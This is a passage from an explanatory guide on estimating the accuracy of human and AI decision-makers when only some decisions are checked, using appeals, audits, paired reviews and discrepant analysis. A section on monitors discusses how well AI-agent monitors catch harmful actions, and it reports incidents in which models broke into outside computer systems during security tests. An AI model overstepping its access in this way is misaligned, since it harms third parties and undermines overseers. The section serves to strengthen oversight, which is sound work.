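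Suppose an independent survey shows that 20% of the cases in the running example, or 2,000, ought to be refused. The human refuses exactly 2,000, so each wrongful refusal is matched by one wrongful approval. The 300 reversals show 300 wrongful refusals and therefore at least 300 wrongful approvals, all uncontested, for an error rate of at least 6.0%. The AI refuses only 1,400 cases, so it has 600 more wrongful approvals than wrongful refusals. Its 180 reversals therefore imply at least 780 wrongful approvals, also uncontested, and an error rate of at least 9.6%.

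| Assumption | Human's error rate | AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0–98.2% | 1.8–98.2% |
| Uncontested decisions are wrong no more often than contested ones | 3.0–62.5% | 1.8–50.6% |
| The selectivity ratio is between 5 and 20 | 7.7–25.0% | 4.9–17.0% |
| The same, and 20% of cases ought to be refused | 7.7–25.0% | 9.6–17.0% |

The ranges still overlap in the last row, so the evaluator can't yet rank the reviewers. A sensitivity analysis instead measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. If both reviewers had the same selectivity ratio, the AI would be better. Since the AI's overturn odds are 0.61 times the human's, the ranking flips if the AI's selectivity ratio is less than 0.61 times the human's.

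| Human's selectivity ratio | Human's error rate | The AI is worse if its ratio is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.0% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 14.3% | 6.1 |
| 15 | 10.0% | 9.2 |
| 20 | 7.7% | 12.3 |

The true ratios are 15 and 7.5, so the AI is worse. An evaluator who doesn't know them has to judge whether the AI's ratio could plausibly be 39% lower than the human's. The RAND survey described earlier suggests that it could. If its respondents appealed as they said they would, the AI's ratio would be about 38% lower, almost exactly at the threshold. An honest evaluator would report that the appeals data are not enough to rank these two reviewers.

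### Comparing human, AI and AI-assisted decisions

An organisation may also want to know whether AI advice improves a human's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to find out despite selective labels. The study used a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. The score comes from a fixed formula based on age and criminal history, and leads to a recommendation of release or cash bail. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who was then arrested again, or required bail from someone who would not have been arrested again if released without it.

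Nobody can observe which bail decisions were unnecessary, but randomisation lets us compare their number between the two groups. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group. Without the score, the judge releases 580 people who stay out of trouble and 170 who are arrested again. With the score, the judge releases 575 and 165. Because cases were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released, so correctly releasing 5 fewer of them means requiring unnecessary bail from about 5 more. That cancels out the 5 fewer releases that ended in an arrest, so the total number of mistakes is about the same with the score as without it.

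The real result was similar. Across 1,891 cases, the score had no statistically significant effect on the judge's mistakes, although the judge agreed with its recommendations about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing them.

This method does not transfer directly to appeals because it relies on the court learning what happens to everyone the judge releases, whereas people contest only some of a reviewer's refusals. Defendants in the trial did not know whether the judge had seen the score, and that feature is still worth copying. If people who receive a decision don't know whether the reviewer had AI advice, that knowledge can't affect whether they contest it.

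The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for that comparison. The judge decided 943 cases without the score. In 89 of them (9.4%), the judge required bail but the score would have recommended release. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released, so they could shift the comparison by up to 9.4 points either way. In another 195 cases, the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, so the outcome is known. The range is narrow when the algorithm mostly agrees with the judge or is stricter, because the outcome of release is known only for people the judge released. Contraction starts with a lenient judge for the same reason.

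The score alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. The judge was better if an unnecessary bail decision counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. In a longer 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues put the threshold at 1.63 for failures to appear and 0.35 for violent crime.

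They also tested Llama 3, a language model, and it too was harsher than the judge. Llama 3 is now old and saw only the score's inputs, so this is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full file. The results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. They do not contradict the New York study, which used a different algorithm and compared it with judges at equal release rates. A recommendation system that favours bail more often than the judge will tend to impose more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks defendants well.

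The same team's later trial in Utah is a much harder case for this kind of range. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 52.7% of cases decided without the score, the judge required cash bail and the score recommended release. Without further assumptions, the unknown outcomes could shift a comparison by more than 50 percentage points either way. The team instead assumes that no unrecorded information affected the judges' decisions. This is plausible because the judges decided from files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the same files. They used a language model to convert the arresting officers' written statements into data they could adjust for.

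In that trial, seeing the score reduced the share of cases in which the judge required cash bail against the score's advice from 52.7% to 46.1%. Whether this was an improvement depends on what counts as a good decision. Imai and colleagues considered what would happen both with and without bail, because bail might prevent one person from committing a crime, make another more likely to commit one, and make no difference to a third. They found that doing so could change the conclusions about which decisions were best.

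Randomising the advice can also change how people use it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) criticises earlier work on the Dane County trial for treating a judge's willingness to follow the score as fixed, when the experiment's design may affect it. For example, a judge who sees a score in only half of cases might rely on it less than one who sees it every time. A trial of AI advice should therefore resemble the planned use as closely as possible, including how often the advice appears.

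## Auditing decisions that nobody contested or flagged

Evaluators use selection models and ranges to infer what a check of the unchecked decisions would have found. An organisation that has kept the files can check some of those decisions directly. If it picks uncontested decisions at random, each one's chance of selection doesn't depend on whether it was wrong or how the person affected felt about it. The evaluator then needs neither an instrument nor an assumption about who contests.

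This kind of check is an audit, in which the evaluator selects each decision with a known probability. The inspectors who sampled Medicare Advantage denials audited refusals this way.

### Filling in the missing part

The appeal body has already checked the contested decisions, so the audit only has to cover the rest:

error rate = contested share × overturn rate + uncontested share × audited error rate

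In the running example, 700 of the human's 9,520 uncontested decisions are wrong, or 7.35%, and 1,020 of the AI's 9,644, or 10.58%. If the audits find exactly those rates, the estimates are

human: 4.8% × 62.5% + 95.2% × 7.35% = 3.0% + 7.0% = 10.0%

AI: 3.56% × 50.6% + 96.44% × 10.58% = 1.8% + 10.2% = 12.0%

The first term, reversals per decision, is the minimum error rate from the appeals record, and the audit adds the mistakes that record misses. Wrongful approvals, which nobody contests, make up 500 of the human's 700 uncontested mistakes and 900 of the AI's 1,020. The arithmetic resembles the Begg–Greenes correction, but random selection guarantees that the correction's assumption holds, whereas appeals data usually violate it.

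The appeals are still useful because they provide checks without extra audits. Combining them with 400 audits of the human's uncontested decisions gives an estimate as precise as one from a random sample of about 580 of all 10,000 decisions.

The formula adds up verdicts from two bodies, so they need to apply the same standard. An evaluator can test this by mixing some contested decisions, unmarked, into the auditors' pile and comparing the two bodies' verdicts on them. The audit should also wait until the deadline for contesting has passed, or some of the "uncontested" decisions will be contested later. If auditors can't find 20 of the 400 files, the audited error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than it appears, which is more than the gap between the human and the AI.

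### How many audits a comparison needs

The standard error of each estimate is

uncontested share × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the error rate among uncontested decisions and n is the number of audits. With 400 audits, this is 1.2 percentage points for the human and 1.5 for the AI. The standard error of the difference is √(1.2² + 1.5²), or about 1.9 points, and the true difference is only 2. In about 15% of such audits, the AI would look better than the human.

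| Audits per reviewer | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting the 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.9 points | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 37% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 64% |
| 2,900 | 0.7 points | 80% |
| 4,000 | 0.6 points | 90% |

"Detecting" here means finding a difference that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference (80% power), the evaluator needs about 2,900 audits per reviewer. This figure assumes an unlimited supply of uncontested decisions. If the evaluator only wants to know which reviewer made more mistakes in these 20,000 decisions, about 2,250 audits each would be enough, because they would cover nearly a quarter of the files.

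A gap of 4 points would need only about a quarter as many audits, and some questions need far fewer. In the earlier example, the AI's appeals record could not prove that it had breached the 2.5% error limit. But a random 100 of its uncontested decisions would typically contain 10 or 11 mistakes, giving an estimated error rate of about 12%, plus or minus 6 points, which is well above the limit.

### Looking harder where mistakes are likely

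An evaluator can get more from the same number of audits by dividing the decisions into groups, called strata, and checking a random sample from each. The groups might be case types or ranges of a score that predicts mistakes.

Suppose that a model marks 1,000 of the human's uncontested decisions as doubtful, and 400 of them are wrong. Of the other 8,520, 300 are wrong. The most efficient way to divide the audits, known as Neyman allocation after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, is to make each group's number of checks proportional to

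N × √(p × (1 − p))

where N is the size of the group and p is its error rate. With 400 audits, this gives 95 checks to the doubtful group and 305 to the other. Each checked decision then stands for 10.5 decisions in the first group or 27.9 in the second. If auditors find 38 mistakes in the first group and 11 in the second, the estimated totals are 400 and 307. With the 300 reversals, that makes 1,007 mistakes, or 10.1%.

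The standard error falls from 1.2 to 1.0 points, about what 580 unstratified audits would give. The square root is largest when half of a group's decisions are wrong, so a group needs few checks for its size if nearly all its decisions are wrong or nearly all are right.

The score doesn't have to be accurate or fair. Wei and colleagues point out that a poor classifier can make an audit more expensive but can't bias it, because people still decide which cases are mistakes and the weights correct for the uneven sampling. This works only if the evaluator gives every decision some chance of selection and records that chance. An auditor who ignores the list and follows a hunch may find more mistakes, but nobody can tell how many other decisions each one represents.

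The allocation formula requires error rates that the evaluator doesn't yet know. In a two-stage design, the evaluator first checks a small pilot sample from each group, then uses the resulting rough error rates to allocate the remaining checks. A group with no mistakes in its pilot sample would get no more checks, so Wei and colleagues add one imaginary mistake and one imaginary correct decision to every group before calculating.

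### How well these designs work

The health-record simulations by Tang and colleagues used a common design in which people read the charts of every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest. Weighting by the known sampling probabilities reduced the naive method's 13-point overstatement of sensitivity to about half a point. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94.1% to 96.1% of the time, depending on the measure.

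A single audit can still be far off. Tang and colleagues also had records for 3,336 breast cancer patients whose charts people had read in full, so they could draw repeated samples and compare each estimate with the true figure. An algorithm had caught 63.0% of the cancers that returned within three years. Over 500 samples, each with 125 unflagged charts, the average estimate was 65.5%, but the middle 95% of estimates ranged from 45% to 87%.

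They then tried a two-stage version, which switched to Neyman allocation only if a pilot predicted a worthwhile gain. It reduced the typical error by about 4% in simulations where the score predicted missed cases well, but brought no consistent improvement on the breast cancer records.

Wei and colleagues found much larger savings. They built a ten-keyword filter and ran it on about 1.7 million online comments that people had already labelled as toxic or not. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones, and 4.1% of the comments it left up were toxic. Estimating that last share to within a fifth of its value, which puts recall between about 29% and 38%, took 2,247 randomly chosen comments. Stratified sampling, with eight strata based on a language model's scores and a pilot of 50 comments in each, took about 940. Halving the margin of error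 took roughly four times as many comments with either method.

The results probably differ because the studies used different kinds of scores. Tang and colleagues sorted patients by the score of the same algorithm that had missed the cases, while Wei and colleagues used a separate model that was much better than the keyword filter. An evaluator auditing an AI reviewer should therefore expect a second model to help more than the reviewer's own confidence.

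Wei and colleagues also estimated recall, the share of personal attacks that moderators had removed, in six Reddit communities. It was about 10% in a politics forum and 84% in a legal advice forum. Both figures are upper limits because Wei and colleagues assumed that every removal was correct. They are also rough because each is based on about 400 labelled comments. By the paper's formula, estimating the share of remaining attacks to within a fifth would take between 1,033 and 5,027. Labelling even 5,027 comments would take less than nine hours at the annotator's speed of 600 an hour.

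### Why checking the flags is not enough

People usually check an AI that labels or flags cases by reading some of what it flagged and counting how many flags were right. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, shows how badly this can mislead. A small language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It missed 55% of the remote jobs but wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the others, so a check of its flags would have found it highly precise without revealing the jobs it missed.

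The model tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once. Long postings were usually for better-paid jobs, so the labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. Labelling more postings would not have helped, because the model would have kept missing the same kind.

Farahat proposes auditing both flagged and unflagged records, using two readers who can't see information that might sway them. When one person read postings with the salary visible, the labels varied with pay about three times as steeply as when the salary was hidden, though Farahat calls this difference suggestive, not conclusive. An audit of decisions needs the same blinding as the re-review of contested cases, and the readers also shouldn't know whether anyone contested the decision.

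*TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that runs AI models, audited records that a model had filtered out as irrelevant. Two people independently read 600 of the rejected records without seeing the model's verdicts or reasons. The plan was to conclude that at least 95% of the rejections were correct if no more than 21 of the 600 turned out to be relevant. A filter can pass a test like that and still lose a large share of the relevant records. The estimated number of relevant records lost was 45, with a 95% interval from 14 to 111, so the filter's recall could have been anywhere from 70% to 95%.

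### Monitors and rare cases

A monitor is an AI that watches a stream of activity and flags some of it for people to check. AI companies use monitors to look for harmful actions by their own AI agents, among other things. The activity a monitor should flag is usually far rarer than mistakes in an appeals system, so a random audit of a monitor is much less informative.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000,000 transcripts, or records of what an AI agent did. The monitor flags 1,000 of them, and staff confirm 200 as true cases. Staff then read 3,000 random unflagged transcripts and find no true cases.

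If n random checks find no cases, the share of cases could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the chance of finding none at that share is (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%. With 3,000 checks, the limit is 0.1%, or about 1,000 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts. The monitor may therefore have caught all the cases, or only 200 of 1,200, a recall of 17%.

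| Random unflagged transcripts read, with no case found | Most cases the monitor could have missed | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 1,000 | 17% |
| 15,000 | about 200 | 50% |
| 58,000 | about 50 | 80% |

Finding one missed case among the 3,000 wouldn't narrow the range for recall much. It would suggest about 333 missed cases in total and a recall of 38%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 96%.

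Checkers can also overlook true cases. If they recognise only 80% of them, whether flagged or not, the 200 confirmed cases imply 250 real ones among the flags, and the monitor could have missed up to 1,250 instead of 1,000. The lowest possible recall is still 17%. It would be lower if checkers did worse on unflagged transcripts, which is plausible because they have no flag to alert them to a problem. Even with a flag, checkers can miss a true case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff sometimes dismissed flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use for too long.

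Researchers who study AI tests face the same problem on a smaller scale. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used AI scanners to search transcripts for faults in the tests, such as tasks where the answer had leaked. They calculated that a usable estimate of recall requires about 100 confirmed faults. To find that many, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts if 10% contained a fault, and about 100,000 if only one in 1,000 did.

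To save reading time, Mohl and colleagues aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each set of tests, then weighted the results by the sampling probabilities. They still struggled to reach 100 confirmed faults, and their estimates were imprecise. One scanner for broken tools had an estimated recall of 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%. The people checking the transcripts could also see the scanners' output, so they may have been less likely to notice faults the scanners had missed.

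Random sampling is unlikely to catch very rare errors. Anthropic had an AI model search 133 million contractor chats for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If such a scan missed one dangerous chat for every million chats searched, it would miss about 133 in all, but a random sample of 3,000 chats would have only a 0.3% chance of including any of them.

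### Sampling just below the threshold

Most monitors give each transcript a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. If the score is reasonably accurate, many of the missed cases should fall just below the threshold, so staff can check a larger share of the transcripts there.

In the example, suppose 9,000 unflagged transcripts score just below the threshold and 990,000 score lower. Staff read 2,000 from the first group and 1,000 from the second. They find 22 cases in the first group and none in the second, which implies about 99 cases in the whole first group. A random sample of 3,000 from all the unflagged transcripts would probably have contained none of those 99.

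If the low-scoring transcripts contain no cases, recall is 200 out of 299, or 67%. But 1,000 clean transcripts can't rule out roughly 3,000 cases among the other 990,000, so recall could be as low as 6%, which is worse than the 17% from the simple random sample. Sampling near the threshold is good for finding missed cases and improving the monitor. Using it to estimate recall, however, requires assuming that low-scoring transcripts are harmless, and the cases that most need finding may be the ones the monitor fails to detect.

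### Planting test cases

An organisation can also create cases with known answers and count how many the monitor catches. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used this method on an AI that looks for mistakes in research papers. The researchers inserted 90 errors into 15 papers and ran the checker on each paper three times to measure its recall. To measure its precision, they reviewed the 316 possible mistakes it flagged in 60 published papers.

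If a monitor catches 80 of 100 planted cases, its estimated recall is 80%, with an interval from about 71% to 87%. For rare cases, no random sample of similar size could be nearly as precise. But the estimate assumes that planted cases are as hard to catch as real ones.

Suppose the monitor catches 95% of obvious cases and 20% of subtle ones. If 80% of the planted cases are obvious, it catches 80% of the planted cases overall. If 80% of the real cases are subtle, it catches only 35% of the real cases. Modeling the planted cases on confirmed ones doesn't solve the problem, because most confirmed cases are ones the monitor could catch. Reporting recall separately for each type of planted case is better, because it lets readers see how much the total depends on the mix of types.

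In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the research organisation GovAI says it knows of only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published information about how they review their internal agents' transcripts after the event. Both test their monitors with planted cases, which are artificial transcripts that contain harmful actions. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts. However, later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it, and Anthropic doesn't report how many planted transcripts reach a person.

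These losses multiply. If monitors cover 90% of activity and flag 80% of the harmful transcripts they see, filters keep 70% of those, and staff recognise 90% of what reaches them, the whole process catches

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 45%

The monitor's 80% would be correct but would measure only one step. GovAI recommends that companies report how much activity they monitor, what share of planted transcripts reaches human checkers, and what share of those the checkers escalate.

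Real incidents discovered another way can also serve as test cases. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The selection missed some relevant transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up among them in August. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four again and no others as serious.

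Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but a scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which a configuration mistake had left internet access open. The larger scan began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have done worse on other kinds of incidents. The first scan also shows that some real transcripts never reach the monitor. Planted cases won't reveal this gap if staff feed them straight to the monitor.

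### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate the total number of cases when there are two ways of detecting them.

Suppose the monitor finds 200 true cases, a second detector finds 150, and 120 of these are the same. The monitor has then caught 120 of the second detector's 150 cases, or 80%. If that is also its recall for cases in general, its 200 cases are 80% of the total, which must be 250. In general,

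total cases = cases found by the first × cases found by the second / cases found by both

The two detectors have found 230 different cases between them, so about 20 have escaped both.

The calculation assumes that the detectors are independent, so the second detector is as likely to find a case the monitor missed as one it caught. Usually both find the same obvious cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. In the example, there could be another 750 subtle cases that neither detector can recognise. The counts would be the same, but the monitor's recall would be 20%, not 80%.

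OpenAI has published a comparison of this kind. GovAI reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. Capture–recapture would therefore estimate the monitor's recall at 100%, but GovAI points out that the result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

The figures from Mohl and colleagues can be used to test the assumption that scanners miss faults independently, because people also checked transcripts that neither scanner had flagged. For leaked answers, a scanner using GPT-5.4 caught 70% of the faults, one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 42%, and at least one of them caught 75%, so both caught the same 37%. Capture–recapture would put the first scanner's recall at 37/42, or 88%, well above the 70% found with human checks. For broken tools, the same calculation gives 76%, close to the 74% found with human checks. The samples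 were small, so neither comparison is exact, but two models from different companies can miss many of the same cases.

A second detector is more likely to be independent of the monitor if it uses different evidence. If the monitor reads an agent's transcripts, the second detector could be a log of network connections or reports from outsiders affected by the agent's actions. A random sample is independent of the monitor by design, but a sample of 3,000 transcripts out of 999,000 has only a 0.3% chance of including any given missed case.

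## Running the AI and the human on the same cases

Capture–recapture depends on the cases both detectors find. If an evaluator only wants to know which of two reviewers is more accurate, the useful cases are the ones where they disagree.

In a paired design, the evaluator picks cases at random, has the human and the AI decide each one independently, and sends only the disagreements to checkers. If the decision is yes-or-no, exactly one of the two is right in each disagreement. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases don't affect the difference between their error counts. Unlike a comparison of overturn rates, this design requires no assumption about who contests which decisions.

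Suppose both reviewers in the running example decide the same 2,000 cases. They disagree on 300, and the checkers find that the human was right in 170 and the AI in 130. The AI therefore made 40 more mistakes, so it is 2 percentage points less accurate. If b and c are the numbers of disagreements in which each reviewer was right, and n is the number of cases, the standard error of the difference is

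√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

which is about 0.9 points here. With a separate random sample for each reviewer, the evaluator would need about 2,600 checks per reviewer, or 5,200 in all, to be as precise. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, a paired study needs about 2,900 cases and 440 checks, compared with about 7,700 checks on separate samples. The audits of uncontested decisions described earlier need fewer, about 5,800 in all, because they also draw on the appeals record.

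The drawback is that both reviewers have to decide every case. If the human has already decided a random set of cases without AI help, running the AI on those files takes little extra work. The evaluator must first remove anything added to the files later, such as the human's notes or the result of an appeal.

### McNemar's test

If the two reviewers were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test, published in 1947, measures how surprising the actual split would then be:

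(b − c)² / (b + c) = 40² / 300 = 5.3

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. Equally accurate reviewers would produce a split at least as uneven as 170 to 130 only about 2% of the time. If the reviewers disagree on only a few cases, the evaluator should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

The disagreement rate also limits how much two reviewers can differ in accuracy. If they disagree on 1% of cases, their accuracy can't differ by more than 1 percentage point, whatever the right answers are. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this limit to test whether an updated AI model is worse than the version it replaces. In replays of model updates, 56% of the harmless ones passed without anyone labelling a case, because the two versions disagreed so rarely. When the test did need labels, it needed a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when labelling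 cases at random.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) shows that when people label every case, whether pairing beats separate samples depends on how the two systems' scores vary together. Pairing helps most when the same cases are hard for both, because they then disagree less.

If a decision has more than two possible answers, such as an essay score, the AI and the human can disagree and both be wrong. In *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention*, an expert examined disagreements between an AI and trained annotators about what text messages meant. In the test set, the annotators were right in 55% of the disagreements, the AI in 39% and neither in 6%. Cases where neither is right take time to check but don't affect the difference in accuracy between the AI and the humans.

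### Mistakes that both reviewers make

Both reviewers were wrong in 70 of the 1,700 cases where they agreed. Including those errors, the AI was wrong in 240 of the 2,000 cases (12%) and the human in 200 (10%). Counting every agreed case as correct removes 70 errors from each total, which lowers the rates to 8.5% and 6.5%. The gap is still 2 points, but the AI appears to make 31% more mistakes than the human, when it really makes 20% more.

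Medical laboratories have long used a method with this flaw, called discrepant analysis. As *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* describes it, a laboratory runs a new test and a comparison test on every specimen, then uses a third test only where the first two disagree. Laboratories had a sensible reason to add the third test, because new DNA-based tests for infections such as chlamydia could find cases that the older method of growing bacteria in a culture had missed, and these would otherwise count as false positives.

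The statistician Alula Hadgu in 1996 and the epidemiologist William Miller in 1998 objected that the method produces biased estimates. Specimens get a third test only when the new and old tests disagree, so the new test's own results help determine which ones are retested. The third test can show that the new test was right when it seemed wrong, but it can't reveal a mistake that both tests made, so the new test's measured accuracy can only rise. The bias is worse if the third test works like the new one and tends to make the same mistakes.

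Laboratories still use the method. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that the new test's agreement with the comparison methods on positive results rose to 95.3% after researchers retested only the discrepant results. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test supported the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers left the original results unchanged because they had used the third test only on disagreements and it had limitations of its own.

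AI researchers have adopted a similar procedure. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that look for unsupported claims in summaries. Two people re-judged cases where the models and the original human label did not all agree, and the researchers treated the other labels as correct. On one dataset, measured accuracy rose by about 4 points for GPT-5 Mini and by 8.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the original labels may well have been wrong, but this procedure could not find mistakes the labels shared with both models. The two people also saw the models' reasons, and if they could not agree, the models' own verdicts counted as votes on the final label.

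### Checking everything that either reviewer refused

The difference in accuracy does not show what kinds of mistakes each reviewer makes. In the running example, the 2,000 cases divide like this:

| | Ought to be refused | Ought to be approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 160 | 30 | 190 |
| Only the human refuses | 140 | 70 | 210 |
| Only the AI refuses | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Both approve | 40 | 1,470 | 1,510 |

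The evaluator knows the totals from the start, and checking the disagreements fills in the two middle rows. The human correctly refused 80 more cases than the AI (140 − 60) but also wrongly refused 40 more (70 − 30). *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* expresses this trade-off as the number of extra false positives for each extra true positive. Here that ratio is 0.5, so the choice depends on whether catching two more bad cases is worth one more wrongful refusal. The ratio applies only where the share of bad cases is similar to the share here.

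To compare rates, the checkers also have to judge the 190 cases that both reviewers refused. Medical researchers use this design when the reference standard is a biopsy, which doctors can't ethically perform on people whose screening tests were all clear. Schatzkin, Connor and Taylor showed in 1987 that it is enough to compare two tests. Let D be the unknown number of positive cases, and TP the number that each reviewer catches. Then

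relative sensitivity = (TP of AI / D) / (TP of human / D) = 220 / 300 = 0.73

D cancels because both reviewers judged the same cases. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that a reviewer wrongly refuses, or 1 minus specificity. The unknown number of negative cases cancels in the same way, so

relative false-positive rate = 60 / 100 = 0.60

The AI catches 73% as many bad cases as the human and makes 60% as many wrongful refusals. Both ratios are correct, but the underlying rates are unknown because nobody has checked the 1,510 cases that both reviewers approved. If none of those should have been refused, sensitivity is 61% for the AI and 83% for the human. If 40 should have been refused, as in the table, it is 55% and 75%. If 400 should have been, it is 29% and 39%.

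Schatzkin and colleagues also showed that McNemar's test works for each kind of mistake separately, here by comparing 140 with 60 and 70 with 30. Cheng and Macaluso explain in *Comparison of the accuracy of two tests with a confirmatory procedure* (1997) how to calculate confidence intervals for the two ratios by treating each case as a matched pair of results. Pepe and Alonzo (2001) compare the design to a case-control study, which can measure how much a risk factor multiplies the risk of a disease but not how common the disease is. They also developed a regression method for testing whether the ratios differ between groups, such as patients of different races.

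Some popular scores, such as F1, which combines precision and recall, require information about the agreed cases even to rank two reviewers. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two classifiers disagree on 3 of 10 items and the second is right on 2 of them. The second is therefore more accurate, but either could have the higher F1, depending on which agreed items are truly positive. In tests on 3,200 pairs of classifiers, with 500 items each, it took an average of about 75 checks, including 55 disagreements, to guarantee choosing a classifier whose F1 was within 0.01 of the better one's.

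If an organisation can't have both reviewers decide every case, it can randomly assign each case to one of them and check every refusal. With equal groups, the ratio of correct refusals still estimates relative sensitivity, as long as both groups contain the same share of bad cases. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof (2021), in *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*, warn that this condition can fail if people know which test they will get. In a cervical screening trial, withdrawal was especially high among women assigned to have a clinician take the sample first. Claimants might also withdraw if they learned that an AI would decide their case.

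### An example from breast screening

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, studied 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists and an AI read each woman's mammogram separately. A panel then reviewed every mammogram that any of them had flagged and decided which women needed further tests.

| | Flagged | Cancers found | False alarms |
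|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,223 | 102 | 1,121 |
| Two radiologists | 1,403 | 105 | 1,298 |
| Average single radiologist | 887 | 88 | 799 |

Compared with the two radiologists together, the AI had a relative sensitivity of 102/105, or 0.97, and a relative false-positive rate of 1,121/1,298, or 0.86. It found 10 cancers that both radiologists missed, but failed to find 13 that at least one of them caught, a difference that could easily be chance. Compared with an average single radiologist, it found 14 more cancers and raised 322 more false alarms, or 23 for each extra cancer.

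These counts don't reflect how aggressive each cancer was. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a relatively low-risk type, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

The study could not count cancers that all three readings missed, so it reported their combined sensitivity as 100%. Lehnen and colleagues cite earlier figures from the German programme, in which screening detected about 71% of cancers. If the two radiologists did equally well here, there were about 148 cancers in all, and the AI found 69% of them rather than the reported 89%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study of a different AI, used 39 months of follow-up, which can reveal cancers missed at screening. It reported a sensitivity of 54% for the AI and 44% for the first human reader.

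Estimating one reviewer's accuracy from the other's past accuracy is risky. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, did this for an AI that checks heart recordings for an irregular rhythm. Experts judged only the 307 of 4,302 recordings on which the old and new versions disagreed. Assuming that the old version still had a specificity of 72.7%, Musgrove and colleagues estimated 87.5% for the new one. They then measured both versions on a fully labelled set from other patients. The new version scored 88.9%, close to the estimate, but the old one scored 81.4%. If they had assumed 81.4% for the old version, their estimate for the new one from the same 307 judgements would have been about 96%.

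### Keeping the comparison fair

The human has to decide without seeing the AI's verdict. If the human in the running example saw it and switched to the AI's verdict in half of the disagreements, regardless of who was right, only 150 disagreements would remain, split 85 to 65. The measured gap would shrink from 2 points to 1 because the human would have become less accurate.

The checkers shouldn't know which decision is the AI's and which is the human's, as in a blind re-review of contested decisions. A checker who makes random mistakes in 10% of cases would narrow the human's lead from 170–130 to about 166–134. Favouritism is more dangerous. If the AI's fluent reasons persuaded the checkers to side with it in 20 of the disagreements where the human was right, the AI and the human would be level at 150 each.

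Many AI studies give checkers this kind of information. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, an expert saw both sides' justifications before judging 85 disagreements. The expert sided with the human in 47% of them and with GPT-5-mini in 31%, and chose something in between for the rest. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, the researchers hid the models' names, but the psychiatrist who judged the mismatches saw both ratings and the model's reasons.

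In the German study, the radiologists first read the mammograms without the AI's results, but the panel could see those results. The published totals imply that the panel recalled 17% of the 861 women whom only the AI had flagged and 40% of the 1,041 whom only radiologists had flagged. Doctors found cancer in 6.7% of the women recalled from the first group and 3.1% of those recalled from the second. The panel may have demanded stronger evidence for the AI's flags, in which case it could have dismissed some cancers that only the AI had spotted, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

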